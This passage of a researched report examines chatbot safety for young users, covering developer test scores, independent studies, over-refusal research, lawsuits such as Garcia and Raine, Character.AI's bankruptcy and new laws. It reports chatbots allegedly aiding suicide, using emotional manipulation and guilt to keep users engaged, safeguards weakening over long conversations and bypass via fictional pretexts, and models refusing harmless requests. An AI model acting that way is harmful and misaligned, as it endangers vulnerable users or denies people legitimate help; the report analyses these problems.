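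OpenAI wrote that it had observed no statistically significant differences from the earlier models. That is surprising for a rise from 0.635 to 0.810. If each score came from *n* independent prompts with one reply each, the standard error of the difference would be

√((0.635 × 0.365 + 0.810 × 0.190) ÷ n)

and a difference of 0.175 would be significant at the usual 5% level once *n* reached about 50. Either the eating-disorder test was smaller than that, or OpenAI's sentence wasn't meant to cover it. With only 50 prompts, the 0.810 itself would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing the number of prompts beside each score.

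The sexual-content result seems to have worsened in the autumn. An updated GPT-6 Luna, the subject of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, reportedly scored 0.904 on the under-18 test, against 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Failures are 1 minus the score, so they rose from 1.6% of test prompts to 9.6%:

0.096 ÷ 0.016 = 6

Failures therefore became six times as common on this test, although the score fell by only 8 percentage points. Teenagers didn't necessarily see six times as much sexual content, because the prompts are unusually hard. The number of prompts also matters, because a rise from about one failure to five out of 50 could easily be chance, while the equivalent rise from 8 to 48 out of 500 could not.

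The fall appears to be recent. When OpenAI released the original GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, it reported that the model beat its GPT-5.6 counterpart on five of the six under-18 tests. The model scored lower on the sixth, self-harm, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. So the October update may have made the model worse on sexual content, or OpenAI may have changed the test. The company regularly warns that it revises its prompts, policies and graders, and that scores from different system cards generally shouldn't be compared directly.

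OpenAI has explained a similar drop before. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse than its predecessor on the general sexual-content test (0.914, down from 0.970). OpenAI said it uses an extra safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotica from reaching users, and adds further restrictions for those it believes are under 18. That is a fair answer for adults using ChatGPT, but it would be weaker for GPT-6 Luna's under-18 score, because OpenAI said in September that it ran those tests with its under-18 protections in place, without specifying which ones.

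Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* notes that ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual roleplay held up in Common Sense Media's tests, but the testing ended before the October update. OpenAI's 0.904 score also describes only one model at one time. The company has since published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

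### Scores fall as conversations get longer

Many of OpenAI's tests grade only a model's last reply. To find problems that develop gradually, the company also has a model play a difficult user who reacts to what the chatbot says, then grades every reply in the conversation.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as its predecessor on the ordinary self-harm test (0.934 against 0.937) but worse in the simulated conversations. There the score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, so the share of forbidden replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression, but said it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users and would investigate the discrepancy.

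Simulated users may push harder than real ones. But OpenAI released the model to paying subscribers while this was unresolved. In September it reported that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well on these tests as the models they replaced, which suggests that it hadn't yet reversed the decline.

A score for individual replies also gives little information about how many conversations go wrong, which families would want to know. In 100 conversations of ten replies each, a score of 0.901 would mean 99 forbidden replies. There could be one in nearly every conversation, or they could make up almost all of ten conversations.

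Anthropic's results show the same pattern more clearly. In December 2025, the company published figures for how often its Claude models responded appropriately to users who might be at risk of suicide or self-harm.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Simulated conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
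| Continuing a real conversation that an older Claude had handled badly | 36% | 73% | 70% |

The three models scored almost the same on single messages, but the older one did much worse in the longer tests. Anthropic acknowledges that the last test is especially hard, because the model has to redirect a conversation in which its predecessor has already made mistakes. These percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic used its own prompts and judged whether replies were appropriate, a higher standard than whether they contained anything forbidden. Anthropic has since released several newer models.

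SAFE-Teen and the study of simulated therapy patients described earlier both found problems that developed or worsened over several turns, which agrees with the companies' own results. OpenAI reports progress on one part of this problem: in its tests, GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than earlier models in conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message revealed a harmful intention.

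### What Google and Meta publish

Google reveals less. In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, it reported the change in policy violations since the previous model, but not how often violations occurred. The figure covered text as a whole, without separate results for self-harm, eating disorders or sexual content. On child safety, Google said only that the model had met the thresholds required for launch.

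Meta has published no comparable set of scores for suicide, eating disorders and romance with teenagers. Its claim that sexual content made up 0.02% of replies to under-18s resembles OpenAI's forecasts for ordinary conversations more than a test score. Some internal results became public at a trial in New Mexico in February 2026. Axios reported that an unreleased Meta chatbot failed about two-thirds of the company's test cases on child sexual exploitation and just over half of those on suicide and self-harm. Meta said it decided not to launch the product after seeing the results. If so, the tests worked as intended, but the same figures for the chatbots Meta did launch would be more useful.

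### Independent tests on suicide

McBain's group (2025) also ran one of the better studies of how chatbots answer single questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, from requests for national statistics to questions whose answers could help someone die. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether they answered directly.

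ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions with very low risk and never answered those with very high risk, as the clinicians would have wanted. They were much less reliable on the questions in between. At the second-highest level of risk, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. But Gemini also often declined harmless questions, including some about statistics.

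Gemini would look safest in a test that counted only dangerous answers, while Claude would look most helpful in one that counted only refusals, because it was the most likely to answer directly across all the questions. The study's weakness is that it provides little information about the quality of the answers. A direct reply to a risky question could be careful or reckless, and a refusal could include a kind word or not.

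Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) at Stanford compared how general-purpose models and licensed therapists respond to statements a client might make during a crisis, such as ones suggesting suicidal thoughts or delusions. The therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and the models less than 80% of the time. Most company scores lack such a comparison, so it is hard to say how good a score of 0.93 is. A chatbot required to score 1 would have to do better than the therapists did.

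Specialist apps aren't necessarily safer. Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) sent 29 chatbots, many of them marketed for mental health, a series of messages describing an increasing risk of suicide. None met the researchers' full standard for an adequate response, and 14 were inadequate. The standard required correct emergency contact details, so, like Common Sense Media's tests, it measured something that "not_unsafe" doesn't.

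### Companion chatbots and young users

Academic studies support the persona tests' finding that companion chatbots do worse than general assistants. Ryan Brewster and colleagues (2025) contacted 25 chatbots while posing as teenagers with urgent problems, including suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. The 10 general assistants responded appropriately in 83% of conversations, compared with 22% for the 15 companions. Assistants referred users to help 73% of the time, and companions 11%. The study included only 75 conversations, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

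The psychiatrist Andrew Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and put six bad ideas to each of ten therapy and companion chatbots to test how well they could say no. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%), and none opposed all six ideas. All ten objected to a boy's plan to try cocaine, but nearly all supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. A sympathetic friend might also go along with the girl's wish, and it contains no words that a filter for dangerous language would flag.

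Compan
ions can also cause harm when users haven't asked for anything risky. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 real goodbyes to popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot's reply used tactics to keep the user chatting, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In the team's experiments with adults, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. OpenAI's emotional-reliance tests cover related behaviour, but most companion app makers publish no equivalent.

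Filters trained on adult conversations may not help young users much. Yaman Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,449 labelled excerpts of conversations between young people and AI, covering 78 kinds of risk. The study found that existing moderation tools missed many of these risks. This is consistent with ChatGPT's difficulty spotting an implied romance.

### The gap on eating disorders

Researchers have tested chatbots on suicide far more than on eating disorders. Amy Winecoff and Kevin Klyman (2025) took a first step by interviewing 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about how chatbots could make eating disorders worse. The seven risks they identified include encouraging disordered behaviour and helping to conceal it, which the developers already forbid. Others include general health advice that is wrong for someone with an eating disorder, and narrow ideas about who gets one.

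A policy-based score can easily miss those last two. If a heavy teenage boy describes starving himself and the chatbot congratulates him on getting healthier, a grader who thinks of anorexia as a disease of thin girls might pass the reply. OpenAI's under-18 score is valuable because few others exist. But the general table in the same system card has no separate row for eating disorders, so it gives no figure for adults, who also get them.

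Researchers could adapt VERA-MH's approach by having a model play people with different eating disorders over many turns and having specialists check the grades. The model should also play healthy people who want ordinary nutritional advice. Otherwise, a chatbot that refused to discuss food would score best.

### Measuring refusals as well

A model that refused every request would score a perfect 1.0 on "not_unsafe". A safety score therefore means little without a measure of how often the model refuses requests it should answer.

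Models that reject more harmful prompts also tend to reject more harmless ones. Justin Cui and colleagues (2025) built OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, in ten categories that include self-harm and sex. They tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the rejection rates for harmful and harmless prompts. Most of those models are now old, and newer training methods reward partial answers, so the trade-off may have eased.

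Anthropic's figures suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 rarely refuses harmless requests, at least simple ones. In December 2025 tests, it refused 0.075% of harmless messages on subjects related to suicide and self-harm. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was both safer and less likely to refuse legitimate requests than its predecessors. But it conceded that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores for resisting attempts to break its rules might reflect a broader tendency to refuse, even when a request was legitimate.

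Both companies' figures are weak evidence of how their models treat novelists, whose scenes are longer and darker than a typical harmless question. A test that included both Ruth's relapse and a real request for help with starving oneself would show whether a model had learned to tell them apart or had just become more willing to talk about food.

### What happens to the people who use chatbots

Like the persona tests, these scores can't show whether a reply harmed or helped anyone. A few researchers have studied users instead. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced two studies by the company and the MIT Media Lab. In one, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended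 conversations.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how long anyone used it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether they would have been better off without it. The effects of the assigned conditions were small and mixed. For example, people assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones.

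In a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, McBain and colleagues (2025) found that about 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those had found it helpful. But users can be satisfied with a chatbot that isn't safe, as the case of Tessa showed. Researchers would need to follow young users for months, with their consent and their parents', to find out whether better scores lead to fewer of them getting hurt.

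## What have lawsuits and new laws changed?

Researchers can't yet say how much chatbots help or harm young users, but bereaved parents have already sued developers. The two best-known cases have had effects even without a verdict, since one was settled and the other hasn't reached trial. In the settled case, a judge let a mother sue over a chatbot app as a defective product. Both developers tightened their rules for teenagers while the families' claims were pending. Legislators have since passed laws, many of them narrower than the rules the large developers already publish.

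### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which she said had contributed technology to the app.

Garcia's complaint alleged that the company had given her son "anthropomorphic, hypersexualised and frighteningly realistic experiences" that left him unwilling to live outside the fiction, as quoted in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026). A chatbot also allegedly asked whether he had a plan for suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

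In *Is Your AI a "Guilty Party" in Civil and Criminal Cases?*, the lawyer Gary Rinkerman (2026) reproduces some of the messages that the court quoted. In one exchange, Sewell told the character that he would keep living and try to get back to her so they could be together. She asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women. In his last conversation, he promised to come home to her and asked what she would say if he could do it right now. The character urged him to. According to the complaint, he died moments later (Brittain, 2025).

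The character's last reply doesn't mention death and would be an ordinary line in a love story. Garcia argued that it encouraged a boy for whom coming home meant dying. A filter might well have missed that meaning, but it wouldn't have needed to catch it if the app had refused to play a 14-year-old's lover. On safeguards, Garcia mainly complained that the app lacked them, such as a check on users' ages, rather than that they weakened over time.

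In January 2025, Character Technologies filed a motion to dismiss, arguing that the case must fail even if everything Garcia said was true. It compared the suit to failed suits over music, films and video games, and said the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred this one too. It also argued that product liability law doesn't apply to services or ideas. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company also argued that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech.

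In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including one that the company had failed to warn parents. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway also allowed claims that Google had supplied a defective component and had knowingly helped to distribute a dangerous product. The second claim against Google relied partly on concerns that its staff had allegedly raised about the technology. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge couldn't yet consider evidence of how Google had responded to those concerns.

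Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she made no finding about why Sewell died. No jury will make one in this case, because the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 and kept most of its terms private.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and died by suicide the following April. He was talking to a general assistant, not a roleplay character. His parents say it became his closest confidant over several months and then helped him to die.

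They sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT advised Adam on suicide methods and offered to help draft his note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal's blog post. They also allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that he used a fictional pretext to get answers it would otherwise have withheld.

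Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI knew. The Raines say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nobody stepped in and the conversations continued. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of blocking requests for copyrighted material but choosing not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published the article conceding that safety training can degrade as a conversation gets longer. That admission supports the family's general point, but it doesn't establish what went wrong in Adam's conversations.

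In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. OpenAI's earlier rules required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, the Raines say, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to help users feel heard and never quit the conversation. That guidance looked sensible earlier as a way to avoid abandoning someone in despair. It could be good advice for a single evening but dangerous over several months if the model also gives out methods of self-harm. The Raines' better argument is probably that OpenAI kept the conversation open without making sure the model followed the ban on giving out methods.

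OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) summarises its answer as blaming the boy's misuse of ChatGPT for his actions. OpenAI said he had broken its terms, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also said he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

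The hundred referrals and the hundreds of flagged messages can both be real. A chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give dangerous help in another, so the referrals don't answer the family's complaint about the other replies. The misuse defence also has a weakness, because in California it generally protects a manufacturer only from misuse it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and a company that writes rules about disguised requests plainly expects people to make them.

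No court has decided any of this yet. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that one judge hear the case and eleven others against OpenAI, and paused all twelve until the courts assigned that judge. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it, presumably because joining newer cases would delay theirs. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

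### Are a chatbot's words speech or a product?

Both sides care about this question because it affects what a family has to prove. A manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by a dangerous defect in its product even if it took reasonable care. But American courts rarely let people sue over ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide lost their suit against its publisher because a federal appeals court held that a book's contents are not a product. The court said the guide was unlike aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

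Conway made a similar distinction. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). She was not ready, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights.

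The free-speech group FIRE argued that Conway had broken with a long tradition of protecting new media. It wanted an appeals court to review the point immediately, but Conway refused permission in July 2025, and the settlement then ended the case. Her ruling is a useful precedent for families, but it doesn't bind other courts, so another judge could easily reject it.

Conway's distinction works well for age checks, because a jury can decide whether an app should have asked Sewell's age without judging anything a character said. It works less well for a character that professes love and objects to rivals. The developer designed the character to behave that way, but nobody can show that the character did so without reading its words, so participation falls on both sides of the distinction.

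Winning the argument about speech wouldn't automatically save a developer, because some speech loses its protection. Older cases about human speakers give a rough idea of where:

| Case | What happened | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *McCollum v. CBS* (California, 1988) | Parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide | The First Amendment protected the song |
| *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (federal appeals court, 1997) | A murderer followed a manual for contract killers | The victims' families could sue the publisher, which had conceded that it meant to help criminals |
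| *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (Minnesota, 2014) | A man posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves | The state couldn't ban encouraging or advising suicide in general, but could ban assisting it, even with words |
| *Commonwealth v. Carter* (Massachusetts, 2019) | A young woman pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide | The court upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter |

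The law protects depiction most and facilitation least, which roughly matches how developers treat them. Encouragement falls in between. The Minnesota court worried that a broad ban would cover general opinions on suicide, while the Massachusetts case concerned sustained pressure on one vulnerable person. A chatbot that writes to one user for months is closer to the Massachusetts case. But judges convicted those defendants partly for what they intended, and it is unclear whose intention would count when a model writes the words.

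Developers might also defend themselves with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. This defence suits a social network better than a chatbot, which composes its own replies. When the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged help to the gunman, she argued against this defence in advance.

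OpenAI asked the court to dismiss that suit in September 2026, saying that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. The shooting has little to do with fiction or intimacy, but a ruling on the First Amendment question could also affect the Raines' case.

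### The states' cases and the Meta verdict

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. The states mainly accuse the company of telling parents and other customers that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also object to its collection of children's data and say it used flattery and imitated human emotion to make people dependent.

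The main claim has a practical advantage over the families' cases because it concerns what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so a court could decide the claim without settling whether ChatGPT's output is speech. The states would still have to show that particular promises were misleading. That would be easier with a specific promise about parental alerts or romantic roleplay, which testers can check, than with a vague assurance.

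Many of the claims resemble ones that Meta settled with states in August 2026 over teenagers' use of social media. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. Meta's internal chatbot tests came to light in that litigation, but the verdict concerned child exploitation on Facebook and Instagram and what Meta had told the public about it, not Meta's chatbots.

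### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It asked the court to let it sell its assets free of existing claims. If the court agrees, people with those claims would generally have to seek payment from the company's remaining money, not from the app's new owner.

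Character.ai's bankruptcy auction had two winners. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists Disney as the buyer of a $20 million package that includes a licence to some of Character.ai's technology. A new firm called Smirks and Pangs would take over the app, its models and its brand for more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

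The sale of Character.ai would include users' conversations. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the buyer's contract of 16 November required a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent. The company says this is not a sale to a data broker, and that adults can keep using the app only if their accounts and histories move with it.

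Attorneys general from thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling user data, but Character.AI's standard sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). They and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, also asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

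By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The judge also made the company reveal that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind Smirks and Pangs.

On 2 December the company said that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or their data, to the buyer. This is a real concession, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the age model missed her, her chats could still be transferred. The company might also transfer the chats of a 19-year-old who confided in a character at 16, because its statement refers to users who are under 18 and doesn't mention conversations from before a user turned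 18. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

### What the laws require

California's SB 243, the best-known law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it may apply to ChatGPT as well as to dedicated companion apps. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if users could reasonably mistake it for a person. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide and self-harm, and for referring at-risk users to crisis services.

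If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to have sex. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The law is too strict about suicide in fiction and too loose about romantic conversations with minors. It makes no exception for fiction, so "suicide content", read literally, could include a scene in an adult's novel. Its rule for minors doesn't mention romance, so a chatbot that followed Meta's old standards might have complied with that rule.

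New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, but for users of every age. Illinois has barred companies from offering AI as a therapist. Washington's law, passed in 2026 and taking effect in 2027, goes further on design by restricting manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged.

There is no equivalent federal law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The inquiry can inform later enforcement, but it doesn't impose rules on how companies behave.

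Members of Congress have proposed several bills. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, which would settle part of the dispute in *Garcia*. The CHATBOT Act, introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

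British law comes closest to the developers' distinction. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to protect children from content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for" suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. That wording covers encouragement and facilitation but allows discussion and depiction. However, the Act was written for social networks and search engines. The regulator, Ofcom, has said the Act covers chatbots that users create and share, but a chatbot that only talks privately to one person and doesn't search the web can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

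Australia dealt with chatbots more directly. In 2025, its online safety regulator registered industry codes that require companion chatbots capable of producing sexual or self-harm material to check users' ages and keep that material from children. The codes took effect in March 2026, and companies that break them risk fines of up to A$49.5 million.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the techniques AI systems use more than the subjects they discuss. It bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, and it requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. A separate product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically diagnosed psychological harm. Its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so European courts may soon face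 the same problem as Conway.

| Measure | Content | Design | Age checks | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm for everyone, some sexual content for known minors | Break reminders for minors | Not required | AI notices, published protocols and, from July 2027, annual reports |
| New York's companion law | Crisis referrals | Detection of suicidal statements | Not required | Regular AI notices |
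| FTC inquiry | Asks questions only | Asks questions only | Asks questions only | Companies must answer the FTC |
| GUARD Act (proposed) | Penalties for chatbots that solicit sex from minors or encourage suicide | No companions for minors | Required | AI notices |
| UK Online Safety Act | Harmful content for children, and illegal content | Risk assessments | Required where a service allows the most harmful content | Published terms and, for some services, reports |
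| Australian codes | Sexual, violent, self-harm and eating-disorder material for children | Safeguards based on risk | Required for higher-risk companions | Some reporting to the regulator |
| EU AI Act | No list of forbidden subjects | No harmful manipulation | Not required | AI notices |

### A duty of care or narrower rules?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a general duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test their chatbots and publish the results. Families could sue if they didn't. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises, and that teenagers may move to whichever chatbot has the fewest safeguards.

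A general duty works well for harms that lists of forbidden content miss. No statute could list every harmless-looking message in a story like Maya's, but a court could ask whether a developer knew its safeguards weakened over long conversations and how it responded.

The group also suggests that compulsory risk assessments would probably have caught the missed crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before its launch. That is less certain, because OpenAI was already testing its models on self-harm and its scores didn't count missing referrals. A law that requires testing without specifying what to measure could produce more reports that still overlook them.

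In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes many of the current proposals. She argues that legislators are copying social media rules that didn't work, such as universal age checks, content restrictions and bans for minors. She says that age checks inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal information, that vague definitions of harm are hard to follow, and that nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with conflicting duties.

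She prefers a "child flag". A parent would mark a device as a child's when setting it up, and apps with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag. This would spare everyone else from showing identification and would work across many chatbots. But parents would have to know about the flag and turn it on, so it would do least for teenagers who have a second phone or whose parents pay little attention.

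Koh argues for mandatory age checks instead, because users will otherwise move to the least restricted service. She notes that Google's protections for registered teenagers don't apply when people use Gemini without an account. Renwen Zhang, a communication researcher she quotes, would turn on youth safety filters by default for everyone. That would protect teenagers who pass as adults, but it would also restrict adult novelists unless they could turn the filters off, and reliably limiting that option to adults would require an age check.

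The US Constitution also limits legislators. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, because children have free-speech rights too. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites, but that law concerned material that states may keep from minors. A law that required identification before anyone could ask a chatbot about depression, or that stopped a pupil from discussing Ophelia's death in *Hamlet*, would be much harder to defend.

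In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other dangers. He worried that this standard would amount to a ban. He was probably right, since even the best models still fail some tests.

A duty to take reasonable care avoids that difficulty by not demanding perfection, but it could make developers too cautious. A company whose chatbot writes Ruth's relapse for a novelist risks a lawsuit if a reader is harmed, while refusing carries little risk. Reporting rules can have a similar effect. California will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they make, and a company could raise that number by showing a helpline to people who don't need one, as ChatGPT did when asked about ADHD. Legislators could reduce both problems by making companies publish both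 the referrals they missed and the harmless requests they refused.
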